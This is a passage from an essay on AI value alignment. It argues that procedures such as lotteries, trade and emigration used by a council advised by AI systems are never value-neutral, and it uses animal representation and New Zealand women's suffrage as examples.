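Anyone who wants to end competition without choosing values will prefer these checks to a list of moral principles. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that the designers of AI systems should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. They could find such principles through a process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. People might then accept results that they would have voted against.

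But each procedure favors some values over others. A lottery for council seats treats all people as equals and leaves out animals. Open borders put a person's wish to leave above the community's wish to stay together. Waiting periods favor people who like the current policy. Trade favors people who already own a lot.

Defenders can reply that these values are thinner than a charter's, meaning they settle less and people with very different views can accept them. This is a good defense of some rules. For example, someone who thinks animals matter as much as people and someone who thinks they don't matter at all can both support publishing the AI advisers' instructions, because that rule hardly favors either view.

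The defense is weaker for rules about who takes part, because the same rule can be thin on one question and quite substantial on another. If the council has decided to phase out help for the herders and only has to choose between five years and twenty, selecting members by lot leaves the answer open. But if it has to decide whether animals count equally, a procedure in which only people vote, trade or emigrate favors one side from the start.

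A procedure can still allow people to change the values built into it. In 1893, New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote, though it didn't let them stand for election until 1919. Rules that excluded women had shaped both decisions, but they didn't prevent the men from changing those rules.

The council could similarly reserve seats for people who speak for the animals. That would build in the view that animals' interests deserve representation, and leaving the seats out would favor the opposite view. The council could reconsider the question at every revision, but until it creates the seats, nobody whose job is to speak for the animals will vote on it.
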